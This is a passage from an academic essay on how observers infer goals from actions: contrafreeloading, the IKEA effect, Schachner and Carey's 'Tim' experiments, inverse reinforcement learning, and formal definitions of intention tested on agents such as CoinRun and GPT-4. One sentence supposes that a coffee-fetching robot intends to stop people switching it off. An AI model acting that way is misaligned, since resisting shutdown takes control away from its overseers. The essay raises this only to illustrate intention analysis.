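Adults sometimes contrafreeload too. Delgado and colleagues mention a 1981 study by Tarte in which younger adults were more inclined than older ones to press a lever for sweets or money they could have had for free. This result is hard to interpret, because people who find a lever in a laboratory may assume the experimenter wants them to press it.

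Better-known evidence suggests that people value things more if they made them. In 2012, Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely reported that people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while people who got the box ready-made bid 48 cents. They called this the *IKEA effect*. It disappeared when people took apart what they had built or failed to finish it, so effort alone didn't produce the effect.

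But someone who values a box more after building it would not necessarily have chosen to build it. People can be proud of having moved house without professional movers and still hire some next time. People may also value what they made because they mistakenly think it is better. In another of the experiments, people valued their own clumsy origami about as highly as other people valued an expert's, and they expected others to agree with them. They could therefore have preferred their own work even if they only wanted a nice piece of origami.

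The IKEA effect also seems to differ from the toddler's wish to do things herself. In 2018, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood found the effect in children, but only from about age five. It didn't depend on how much effort the children put in, and ownership alone didn't explain it.

In a choice test, adults may choose to act for themselves simply because they trust themselves more than others. Owens, Grossman and Fackler accounted for this in an experiment published in 2014. Participants could win money by betting either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would, and they separately estimated how likely each was to be right. They bet on themselves 65% of the time, whereas people with the same estimates who cared only about money would have done so 56% of the time. The researchers calculated that the average person gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings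 to keep control.

In 2017, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot found a similar preference in a different task where people could pay an adviser to choose for them. Participants made too many of the choices themselves, even after the researchers accounted for how good they thought they were at choosing, and they seemed to know this was costing them money.

The people in these experiments presumably wanted the money however it came, but were willing to pay a little to get it through their own answers or choices. They may have wanted to earn it, or just enjoyed answering and choosing. We could find out by giving them the full prize in advance and offering them the same questions with nothing at stake. People who like quizzes would probably still answer, but people who wanted to earn the money would no longer have that reason to.

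## When should an observer conclude that the movement itself was the goal?

A parrot that pops the lid off an empty cup seems to want to pop lids. We can explain any movement this way, because it is exactly what we would expect from an agent that wanted to make it. If a woman sweeps a path with three long strokes and a short one, perhaps she wanted to make those strokes. If she had made four long strokes, we could have said she wanted to make four. Wanting a clear path can't explain her strokes so precisely, since there are many ways to sweep a path.

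An observer could explain any movement by saying that the person wanted to make it, so we learn very little about the person from that explanation. But people do sometimes move for the sake of moving, so the observer can't ignore the explanation and needs a way to tell when it is likely to be true.

### The twitching robot

Decision theorists describe an agent by a *utility function*, which gives a number to everything that might happen, and they assume that a rational agent does whatever has the highest expected utility. One argument for this is that other people can exploit an agent whose preferences are circular. If an agent prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries and apples to bananas, and will pay a penny for each swap it prefers, a trader can take three pennies from it and leave it with the apple it started with.

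Some people have concluded from such arguments that any sufficiently capable agent will pursue goals. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that even a robot that does nothing but twitch maximises a utility function. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the robot's next action. We can then define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the robot does a after h, and 0 otherwise

The robot gets the highest possible score every time. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that we can define a similar function for every object in the universe.

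In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Grace (2021) disagrees with Shah about what to expect of advanced AI but illustrates his point vividly. She suggests that the robot might be "a creature of more refined tastes" that cares about whole histories, not just separate successes. Similarly, a passenger who pays an airline and ends up back where she started wouldn't feel cheated, because she wanted the trip itself.

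But maximising this function is different from wanting to twitch. A robot that wanted to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to recharge its battery and to pull its arm free if we held it. A robot whose motors follow a random number generator would have no reason to do either. Both robots maximise the function, and the second would still maximise it after its battery ran down, because lying still would then be what it does. Someone with an action goal wants a particular kind of movement, so we can predict some of what she will do to get it, but we can't use the function to predict anything until we already know what the robot does.

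The *Comment* partly answers Shah by arguing that something's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you, if you find it useful to think of it as maximising utility. Learning that a woman wants a clear path lets us predict where she will sweep next, whereas learning that a robot maximises a function constructed from its own twitches doesn't help us predict them.

### Three explanations of one sweeper

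Computer scientists face a similar problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, where they try to infer what a person wants by watching what she does. They try to explain her behaviour with a *reward function*, which scores each action in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on the method in 2000, and researchers have known since then that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every score, for example, doesn't change which action is best. Observers can remove some of the rest by watching the person in more situations.

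Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an ambiguity that more observation can't remove. It arises when we don't know how good the agent is at getting what it wants. They treat an agent as a reward function *R* together with a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy *π*, a rule for what to do in each situation:

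p(R) = π

For any reward function and any policy, there is some planner that maps the reward function to the policy. So we can't infer anything about the reward from the policy without making assumptions about the planner.

Suppose a woman sweeps her path whenever there are leaves on it and stays indoors when there are none. We would normally say that she wants a clear path and is fairly good at getting one, but other explanations fit the same behavior. She might want nothing and have a planner that produces this policy anyway, which would make her sweeping rather like a habit. She might, like Shah's robot, get a reward of 1 for whatever she does in each situation and 0 for anything else. Or she might get a reward of −1 for whatever she does and have a planner that always chooses the worst option.

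Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the first explanation is no simpler than the last three, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Every explanation has to reproduce the woman's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The last three add only a few instructions to such a description. A sensible explanation also has to separate what she wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, and they expect this to take more information. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, which in this case is that she wants the path buried in leaves and is systematically bad at getting what she wants.

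The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion is therefore limited to "reasonable" languages, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. But their argument assumes the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, so running more tests like free delivery wouldn't solve the problem. The table of tests worked only because we assumed the sweeper does whatever gives her the highest total.

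Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions about what agents want or how well they plan, and that behaviour alone can't provide these assumptions. People seem to share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

### How many movements might she have wanted to make?

Schachner and Carey (2013), in *Reasoning about 'irrational' actions*, make one such assumption explicit. They argue that because an agent might want to make so many different movements, an observer should think it unlikely in advance that the agent wants to make any particular one. They call the goal of making a movement a *movement-based goal*. This is an action goal, which we call a movement goal for short.

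Their argument uses Bayes' rule. Before the observer sees the agent move, she assigns each possible goal a probability, called its *prior*. She then multiplies each prior by how probable the observed movement would be if the agent had that goal, and compares the results.

Suppose we know that a computer prints numbers from 1 to 100 and that it prints either even numbers or powers of two. It prints 16 and then 64. Both rules allow this, but the second makes it more probable, because the range contains fifty even numbers and only seven powers of two. If the computer picks at random from the numbers its rule allows, the chance of getting 16 and then 64 is 1 in 2,500 under the first rule and 1 in 49 under the second. So if we thought the rules equally likely to begin with, we should now favour powers of two by about 51 to 1.

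"She wanted to make some movement or other" is like the rule about even numbers, because it allows too much. To see how this works for goals, suppose that ten outcome goals share a prior of 0.5, so each has 0.05, and that a thousand movement goals share the other 0.5, so each has 0.0005. We then see an agent follow a path that has a probability of 0.5 under one of the outcome goals and practically none under the other nine. Exactly one movement goal fits the path, and it predicts it with certainty:

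outcome goal: 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025

movement goal: 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005

The outcome goal wins by 50 to 1, although the movement goal predicted the path better.

Now suppose the path leads nowhere in particular and has a probability of only 0.00001 under each of the ten outcome goals:

all ten outcome goals: 0.5 × 0.00001 = 0.000005

movement goal: 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005

This time the movement goal is favored by 100 to 1. The observer should infer a movement goal only when no plausible outcome explains the movement well.

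We can't change the answer just by dividing movements more finely. If we divide each path into a thousand more detailed ones, there are a million movement goals, each with a prior of 0.0000005. That lower prior alone would make the outcome goals 10 times as probable as the movement goal, even when the path led nowhere. But any particular detailed path also becomes about a thousand times less probable under the outcome goals, so the movement goal is still 100 times as probable.

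A more serious problem is that the calculation treats the two kinds of goal as mutually exclusive. When leaves cover the path, a woman who wants both to clear it and to sweep for its own sake may sweep exactly like one who wants only to clear it, so watching her shouldn't change our opinion about whether she has both goals. If an outcome explains someone's movements well, we don't need to suppose that she also enjoys making them, but we haven't ruled it out.

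### Tim and the coloured balls

To test whether people reason like this, Schachner and Carey showed 128 American adults a short animation of a character named Tim. He jumped, slid left and came back, jumped, slid right and came back, then jumped and slid left again. Twenty-six participants saw coloured balls above him and a coloured box on each side, so he seemed to be putting each ball in the matching box. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Everyone agreed that Tim's actions were intentional.

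When asked what Tim's intention was, all 26 people who saw the balls said he was sorting them. Of the 102 who saw the empty space, 50 gave a movement goal, such as jumping and then moving from side to side. Another 33 gave an outcome goal, and many of them imagined something that wasn't on the screen, such as a fence he wanted to jump over or an object he wanted to catch. A few said he was dancing, exercising or entertaining himself. Only two said he had no intention.

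The participants then watched the animation again with one more move at the end. A move to the right would continue the pattern, but the last ball was yellow and belonged in the box on the left. Nearly all of those who had seen the balls expected Tim to go left (24 of 26). Most of those who had given a movement goal expected him to go right (36 of 43). Those who had seen the same empty space but given an outcome goal were divided, with 15 of 26 expecting him to go right.

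These predictions suggest that the people who gave a movement goal meant what they said. But they had to notice the pattern to describe it, and they may have expected it to continue whether or not they thought anyone wanted it to. We could check this by pointing out the pattern to everyone before asking what they expect.

People may also have described the movements only because they couldn't think of an intention. In their second experiment, Schachner and Carey tested this by asking 62 new participants what Tim was keeping secret, another question they couldn't answer. Of the 60 included in the analysis, 42 said that they didn't know or that there was no secret, and nobody said that the movements were the secret. So people are willing to admit that they don't know something about Tim, but this may be easier to admit about a secret than about the intention behind an action they have just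 watched.

In the same experiment, some participants saw Tim asleep while a machine pushed him along the usual path. None of the 30 said he intended the movements, and 27 said he intended to sleep. When he moved by himself, 14 of 30 gave a movement goal. So people infer movement goals only when they think the agent is moving on purpose. The invented numbers above don't account for the possibility that the agent has no goal, which an observer would need to rule out first.

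In the third experiment, Tim held a star near a box with a star on it. He either jumped towards the box and stopped, or jumped back and forth up to five times. Schachner and Carey analysed 30 people's answers for each version.

| Tim's jumps | Gave a movement goal | Gave an outcome goal |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the box | 0 | 28 |
| Towards, away | 10 | 12 |
| Towards, away, towards | 12 | 15 |
| Towards, away, towards, away | 13 | 16 |
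| Towards, away, towards, away, towards | 10 | 14 |

(Some people gave more than one goal, and some gave neither kind.)

Tim finished in the same place after one, three or five sets of jumps, but people inferred that the movement was his goal only when he had also jumped away. Schachner and Carey concluded that this inference depends on whether the movement is an efficient way to get an outcome, not on whether it changes anything. This counts against Cristine Legare and Harvey Whitehouse's proposal that people pay attention to exact movements when an action leaves the world unchanged.

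Even when Tim jumped back and forth, more people gave outcome goals than movement goals. Some said he was teasing the box, or that he wanted to put the star in it but kept losing his nerve. These explanations fit five sets of jumps as well as two, which may be why further jumps didn't clearly lead more people to give movement goals. With only 30 people in each group, though, the experiment could have missed a modest increase. Many people seem more willing to think of an unusual outcome than to accept that someone just wanted to jump.

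In an earlier experiment, reported in *Spontaneous goal inference without concrete external goals*, Schachner and Carey (2011) asked people whether movements like Tim's could be dance, exercise or ritual. People who thought the movements were the goal rated all three as more likely than others who had watched the same animation did. Schachner and Carey suggest that our concepts of dance and ritual are built partly on the idea of wanting to make a movement.

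### What do infants expect?

Many infant experiments treat expecting a movement as the opposite of understanding a goal. In 1998, Amanda Woodward showed infants a hand reaching for one of two toys and then swapped the toys' positions. Infants who looked longer when the hand took the same path to the other toy seemed to have expected it to reach for the original toy. An infant who instead expected the hand to take the same path would count as having missed the goal.

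György Gergely and colleagues used a similar idea in 1995 when they showed infants a circle jumping over a barrier to reach another circle, then removed the barrier. One-year-olds looked longer when the circle made the same jump, now unnecessary, than when it went straight across. They seemed to expect the circle to take the shortest way to its goal.

Both experiments are good evidence that infants understand outcome goals. But Schachner and Carey point out that an infant who expects the same movement may still see a goal, because she may think the hand or the circle wanted to move that way. Infants younger than five or six months typically don't infer outcome goals. Schachner and Carey speculate that these infants might still understand movement goals, because they often kick and wave their limbs with no obvious purpose but can't yet reach for things or crawl to them.

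An infant may, however, expect a movement to happen again just because it has happened before. That makes it as hard to show that an infant attributes a movement goal as it was to show that the twitching robot wants to twitch. Schachner and Carey's second experiment suggests a test in which infants see one hand that moves by itself and another that a machine visibly pushes along the same path. If they expected only the first hand to repeat its movement, they would be doing more than expecting the past to continue, though they might have learned only that hands and machines behave differently.

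### Copying useless steps

Children who watch an adult open a box often copy steps that don't help open it, such as tapping the lid. Psychologists call this *overimitation*. Derek Lyons and colleagues found evidence in 2007 that children sometimes copy such steps because they wrongly believe the steps are necessary. Schachner and Carey suggest that children may also think the adult wanted to make those movements. If so, a child who taps the lid may be copying the adult's goal, just as she would be if she copied an adult who simply opened the box.

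Schachner and Carey's explanation predicts that people will copy movements more exactly when no outcome explains them, and several experiments fit this. In 2005, Malinda Carpenter and colleagues had infants watch an adult make a toy mouse hop across a table. The infants copied the hopping much more often when the mouse ended up at an empty spot than when it ended up in a toy house. In other experiments, an adult reached for her own ear, and children touched the ear on the same side but often used the other hand. When the adult grasped the air beside her ear, they were more likely to use the same hand she did.

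In a related 2002 study by Gergely and colleagues, infants saw an adult switch on a lamp by pressing it with her forehead. They were more likely to copy her if her hands had been free. The usual explanation is that infants assume an adult who could have used her hands must have had some reason to use her head. If Schachner and Carey are right, the infants may have thought her reason was that she wanted to press the lamp with her head.

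Adults overimitate at least as much as children. Schachner and Carey take this as further support for their account, presumably because adults are less likely to misunderstand how a simple box works. But adults may also copy a useless step to be polite or to do what they think the experimenter wants.

The explanations make different predictions about a child who forgets to tap the lid and opens the box anyway. If she thought tapping was needed to open the box, she has no reason to tap it now. If she thought the adult wanted both to tap the lid and to open the box, and she is copying both goals, she might tap it afterwards. If she thought the adult wanted to open the box in that particular way, she might close it and start again. None of these results would show that the child enjoys tapping, because she may only want to do what the adult did.

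### Goals that people recognise at once

Clarke, in *Goal Ascription for the A-rational*, doubts that people always identify goals by looking for the best explanation. When Bob takes a biscuit from a tin, he may have wanted the biscuit, whatever was in the tin, or something else, and almost anything we know about Bob could be relevant to working out which. Reasoning that takes all this into account should be fairly slow, but people sometimes respond to goals very quickly.

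Clarke cites a study in which three-month-old babies adjusted their arms and legs to be picked up, perhaps within a tenth of a second of the adult starting to approach. In another study, experienced tennis players responded to the direction of an opponent's serve within 127 milliseconds of the movement starting, which is about as long as it takes to recognise a speech sound. Adults can also tell what someone will do with an object from the speed of her wrist and the shape of her grip, apparently without knowing that they are using this information.

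As Clarke acknowledges, these results are hard to interpret. The babies may have been responding to a familiar movement without understanding what it was for. People could also follow Bayes' rule quickly and unconsciously, so speed alone doesn't rule out that they are weighing explanations.

If Clarke is right, and Schachner and Carey are too, people might recognise a movement goal more slowly than an outcome goal. An observer may see at a glance that Bob is reaching for a biscuit, but before concluding that Tim just wants to hop, she has to rule out other explanations for his hopping. We could test this by timing how long people take to say what Tim wants when the balls are present and when they are absent.

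### Agents and devices

An observer who can't find an outcome that explains a movement may also conclude that there was no goal. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a way to calculate the probability that something is an agent, which pursues a goal, rather than a device, which just responds to its inputs. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished explaining something by physics from explaining it by beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict with Newton's laws than by supposing that it wants to reach the ground. But a Go-playing program may consist of a vast list of numbers, and then it is much easier to predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win.

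Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They gave equal priors to two descriptions of the triangle, as an agent and as a device. If it is an agent, it wants one of the balloons and usually takes a best step towards it, but sometimes makes mistakes. If it is a device, its next step depends only on its last step and what is in front of it. There are over a hundred trillion possible rules for such a device, so the method has to learn from the triangle's movements which one it follows. The first time the triangle is in a given situation, the method gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has gone right in that situation nine times out of nine, the probability that it will do so again is 10/13.

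When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 900 times as probable as the device description. When it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though 36 would have been enough, the method still classified it as an agent because that balloon was hard to reach. When it moved at random, neither description fit well, but the device description had a probability of 92%. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then went to a different one. The method classified it as an agent only when allowing for agents that change their minds.

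When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was over a hundred million times as probable as the agent description. Orseau and colleagues call this a typical example of behaviour that needs no goal to explain it. But their agent description included only goals involving balloons, so a triangle that loved running in circles would also count as a device. Similarly, a rat that enjoys pressing a lever can seem to be acting out of habit.

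Their formula lets us calculate what would happen if we added running in circles as a fifth goal. An agent that takes the only best step 25 times out of 25 gets a probability of 1/26, because the method allows for every possible rate of mistakes. If the five goals have equal priors, the comparison is:

agent: 1/5 × 1/26 ≈ 0.0077

device: ≈ 0.000000015

The agent description is now about half a million times as probable, although the triangle has done nothing new. After seeing its path, we added the goal that fitted it, which is the same trick that made the twitching robot look rational.

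A fair comparison would also include the other movements the triangle might have wanted to make. If only one of them fits the path, the two descriptions are about equally probable with some 2.5 million equally likely goals. The triangle is probably a device if there are more goals than that, and an agent if there are fewer. So Schachner and Carey's argument helps here too, but only if we can say how many movements a triangle might want to make and how likely it was to want each one.

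### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Orseau and colleagues call their probabilities subjective because they depend on the observer's biases and on what she already knows. Schachner and Carey's argument depends on these too. If the path in our example is a well-known dance step, an observer who knows the dance might give that movement a prior of 0.01 instead of 0.0005. The odds in favor of an outcome goal would then drop from 50:1 to 2.5:1. All of Schachner and Carey's participants lived in the United States, and people who grew up with different dances and rituals might interpret Tim's hopping differently.

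An observer's ignorance can matter even more. Someone who has never heard of germs watches a surgeon scrub his clean-looking hands for several minutes. She can't think of an outcome that would explain this, so she may conclude that the scrubbing is a ritual he wants to perform for its own sake. Her conclusion is reasonable given what she knows, but it is wrong. We can make the same mistake with animals, because we may not know what a gerbil gets from a dark tunnel or what a goose feels against her bill.

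There may still be a fact about what the surgeon wants. Observers with different priors can come to agree if they see the agent in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Suppose a woman who wants only a clear path has a 5% chance of sweeping one that is already clear, perhaps because she hasn't looked, while a woman who loves sweeping has a 90% chance. Each time we see a woman sweep a clear path, the odds that she loves sweeping rise by a factor of 18. If the occasions are independent, three of them raise the odds by a factor of 5,832. An observer who started at 50 to 1 that she wanted only a clear path now favours the view that she loves sweeping by about 117 to 1, and one who started at 1,000 to 1 favours it by about 6 to 1.

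The occasions may not be independent, though. If the woman sweeps out of habit, or to keep warm, she will probably sweep on all three mornings, and both observers will become more confident in the same wrong conclusion.

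## Can the test be turned into a definition that also works for artificial agents?

Observers can disagree about what a woman with a broom probably wants and still agree on what it would mean for her to want a clear path. Several researchers have tried to define this mathematically, partly so that people can judge what an artificial agent intended when it causes harm. They start by asking what the agent would have done if its action had made no difference to the outcome, a question similar to those behind the four tests.

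### Fixing the outcome and changing the action

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) describe a situation with a *causal model*, which lists variables and gives an equation for how each depends on the others. One variable is the agent's action. The agent assigns a probability to each way the world might be and maximises expected utility.

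They define intending an action separately from intending an outcome. An agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and expected none of the alternatives to be better. By that definition, all four of our sweepers intend to sweep, so we could only tell them apart with the definition for outcomes.

For outcomes, we choose a set of variables *O* and fix them at the values that the action *a* would give them. We then imagine that the agent does something else, *a′*. The agent intended to affect those variables if *a′* is now at least as good as *a* was:

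EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, with O fixed as a would leave it)

EU stands for expected utility. The set must also be minimal, meaning that fixing only some of its variables wouldn't be enough. If a variable belongs to some minimal set, the agent intended to affect it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply this to the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever, which sends it down a side track where it will kill one man. If each death counts as −1, pulling the lever has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has a utility of −5. If the five would survive whatever the agent did, he could do nothing and nobody would die, so he intends to save them. If the man would die whatever the agent did, six people would die if he did nothing, so he would still pull the lever. He therefore doesn't intend the man's death, though he knows it will happen.

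In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and the five people survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. The agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him if the model has separate variables for the hitting and the death, but intends the death as well if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the model. They think the single-variable model is appropriate for an agent who can't imagine hitting the man without killing him.

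A student deciding whether to study is a harder case for the definition. Studying itself is worth -1 to her, but it gets her good grades, worth 10, which lead to a job worth another 10, for a total of 19. Either the grades or the job would have been reason enough to study, so she seems to intend both. If we fix the job and she doesn't study, she gets only 10. If we fix the grades, the job follows, and she gets 20 without studying. Fixing the grades alone is therefore enough to make not studying the better choice, so the minimal set leaves out the job, and by the definition she doesn't intend to get one.

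Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades give her. If we assign the first 10 to that feeling, fixing either the feeling or the job leaves her with 10, while fixing both gives her 20, so she intends both. This produces the right answer, but a modeller would be unlikely to add the variable without already knowing that answer.

What an agent intends also depends on which alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and will impress his girlfriend. If he would otherwise have had no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. But if people expected him to take a different job with the same pay that would have pleased his parents instead, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have earned the money either way.

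### Reasons and circumstances

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) revises this definition and builds its own in three steps. In the first, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good as the one it chose, once that other action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too.

Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car, as he knew it would. If he were going to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be at least as good for him as burning it, so he intends to get the money. If Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

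The same step also covers outcomes that an agent intends as a means to its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that part of its plan if the beans were already there. It may also intend to stop people from switching it off before it has fetched the coffee.

The second step deals with agents that have several reasons for an action. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and reduce her taxes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each benefit is worth 2 to her and the donation costs her 3, so donating leaves her with 3. If we guarantee only that people get the help, keeping her money leaves her with 2. She still donates, so under the first step alone, she wouldn't count as intending to help anyone. If we guarantee any two of the benefits, keeping her money leaves her with 4, which is better than donating.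 One benefit isn't enough, so each pair is a minimal set, and she intends all three benefits because each belongs to a pair. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because guaranteeing it never helps make keeping her money as good as donating, so it isn't in any minimal set.

The third step treats circumstances the way the second treats reasons. Suppose a spy sends signals to lead enemy submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't get through, and the submarine picks a direction at random. If it heads for the mines, the spy gets what he wanted, but he didn't intentionally cause it, because it would have happened whatever he did. We therefore guarantee the outcome only in the smallest set of circumstances that makes another action just as good. That set leaves out circumstances where the outcome would have happened anyway, because a guarantee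 makes no difference there.

Ward and colleagues use this step to correct what they see as a mistake in the earlier definition. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends a result only if it intends to affect the relevant variable and the result is the best one its action might have. Ward and colleagues imagine a program that recommends videos and scores when a user watches them. Occasionally the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program an even higher score, but nothing it recommends can send anyone to sleep. On the earlier definition, the program intends the user to fall asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary watching, even though that watching is the reason for its choices. On the new definition, it intends only the watching that it causes. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intends an outcome by their definition, its beliefs imply that its decision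 causes that outcome.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had similarly thought it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the jackpot, and suggested saying "hopes" when the result is uncertain. They added that an agent might hope for any reasonably good result, not just the best. That would bring back the ordinary watching but still include the sleeping user. The objection therefore seems right about intention, since a program can hardly be trying to bring about something it believes it can't influence.

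### A definition without utilities

We seldom know what an agent believes or how much it values each outcome, and it is unclear what a language model's utilities would be. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a behavioural version of their definition. We fix some outcomes and see whether the agent changes its behaviour. If it does, and fixing a smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would not have changed its behaviour, the agent behaviourally intends to cause those outcomes.

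They prove that this version agrees with the one based on beliefs and utility if the agent meets two conditions. It must be *robustly optimal*, meaning that it does whatever has the highest expected utility after any change we make to the situation. It must also choose its original action over the alternative only when that action is strictly better. Otherwise, if the guarantee made the two actions equally good, it might still choose the original one and appear not to have intended the outcome.

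Real agents often fail the first condition. A woman who sweeps out of habit, or who doesn't notice that the path is already clear, isn't doing what is best for her. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal how well an agent plans, so an observer can't tell from it whether an agent meets the condition. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their behavioural version may attribute intentions to anything that adapts. For example, a thermostat that turns off the heating when the room is already warm would count as intending to warm the room.

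Compagno (2024), in *A Counterfactual View of Intention*, objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume people maximise utility, so they explain an action by showing that it would have been the best choice. Compagno wants to start with what people actually do and then ask whether it was rational. Ward and colleagues' behavioural version partly does this, but it still relies on the assumption of utility maximisation to connect behaviour with reasons.

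Compagno's *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) proposes blocking an effect instead of guaranteeing it. To find out whether athletes train in order to win medals, we could bar a random selection of them from competitions and see whether they train less than the others. Means are harder to test, because blocking a means can also block the end. If exercise makes people lose weight and losing weight makes them fit, preventing the weight loss also prevents the fitness. Compagno suggests preventing only the fitness, with a protein-free diet. If people continue to exercise, they weren't doing it to get fit, but they may have been doing it to lose weight.

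This is the blocked-outcome test applied to a causal model, so it can't separate an outcome goal from an own-doing goal.

### Applying the definition to the four goals

None of these papers applies its definition to the four goals, so the calculations below are our own extension of Ward and colleagues' framework. Their framework lets utility depend directly on the agent's action, which is necessary to represent someone who values sweeping for its own sake. Suppose again that each thing the sweeper values adds 3 to her utility and that the effort of sweeping subtracts 1. The leaves on the path will stay there unless she sweeps, and her only alternative is to stay indoors. Now suppose we guarantee that the path will be clear even if she stays indoors.

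This amounts to having a neighbour ready to clear the path, so the totals are the same as in the choice test. Only the woman with the outcome goal does at least as well by staying indoors, so by the definition only she intends a clear path.

The answer is right for the action goal, since that woman doesn't care about the path. But the formal definition allows any variable in the model to be an outcome, including the agent's own decision. If we could guarantee that she would sweep even if she chose to stay indoors, choosing to stay indoors would be just as good, so by this definition she intends to sweep. The same is true of the other three women, and of any agent that prefers what it is doing to the alternative, so we have to exclude the action from the possible outcomes to tell the goals apart. The woman with the action goal then intends no outcome, although she has a good reason to sweep.

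The answer is wrong for the double goal. The woman with this goal wants a clear path as much as the woman with the outcome goal does, but she would still go out if a clear path were guaranteed, because otherwise she would miss the sweeping. By the definition, then, she doesn't intend to clear the path. If she enjoyed sweeping only a little, she would let the neighbour do it, and by the definition she would intend to clear the path. The definition therefore makes her intention depend on how much she likes sweeping, even though the path matters equally to her in both cases.

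We could use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's solution and add a variable for her enjoyment, but this works only if she wants a feeling that she could have without sweeping, as in the experience machine. She gets 5 from sweeping. If she stayed indoors, she would get 6 with both the enjoyment and the clear path guaranteed, but only 3 with just one of them guaranteed, so she would intend both. But if she wants to actually sweep, nothing can give her that while she stays indoors.

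The woman with an own-doing goal presents a different problem. She sweeps in order to clear the path, even though she doesn't want it clear regardless of who clears it. The definition misses this purpose when her only alternative is to do nothing.

Suppose she also has a leaf blower with a flat battery. Using it would lower her utility by 0.5 and achieve nothing. Now suppose we guarantee that the path will be clear if she uses it. If she counts that as clearing the path herself, the blower gives her 2.5, which is more than the 2 she gets from sweeping, so she now intends to clear the path under the definition. That is the right result if she promised to clear it and doesn't care how. If she insists on using the broom, the blower gives her −0.5 even with the guarantee, and the definition still misses her goal.

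So we can learn more by repeating the comparison with a different alternative. The table shows whether each woman intends a clear path.

| Goal | Alternative is staying indoors | Alternative is the leaf blower |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome goal | Yes | Yes |
| Action goal | No | No |
| Double goal | No | No |
| Own-doing goal, with any tool | No | Yes |
| Own-doing goal, with the broom only | No | No |

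Three of the rows are still the same. Compagno's method would separate one of them, because the woman who insists on the broom stops when the wind keeps blowing the leaves back, while those with an action goal or a double goal continue. We would then need the acceptance test to tell the action goal from the double goal.

Experimenters often deliver an outcome in advance instead of guaranteeing it. A woman who wants to clear the path herself then stays indoors, as in the free-delivery test. Someone who mistook the delivery for a guarantee would wrongly conclude that she intended a clear path however it came about.

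### Coins and bananas

Ward and colleagues use their behavioural definition to interpret experiments on artificial agents. The first agent is a program that another team trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of each level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and collects a coin, normally at the right-hand end. The team used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it still ran to the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. A second program, trained on levels with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end when it had a coin in front of it, so by the definition it had intended to get the coin.

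They reinterpret earlier experiments and give no figures for how often either program behaved in these ways. They also say they couldn't check every set of outcomes, so the first result shows only that the coin wasn't a sufficient reason by itself. A program that wanted both the coin and the end of the level would also have kept running.

The result also doesn't show whether the first program wanted to reach the right-hand end or just to run right. We could start it at that end and see whether it keeps trying to run right, against the wall. If it does, it may want to run right, or it may have learned a response, like the rats that always turned right.

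Ward and colleagues also tried the definition on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. They told it that its goal was to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. It simply agreed when the user suggested a banana in the opening message, but kept hinting when the user suggested an apple. By the definition, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but not "apple". When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey".

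In another test, a user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin, unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help.

They present these as demonstrations and show single conversations, so we don't know how reliably GPT-4 would have responded the same way. The banana test also brings about the outcome in advance, so a model would stop hinting whether it wanted the user to say "banana" by any means or wanted to get the user to say it through its own efforts.

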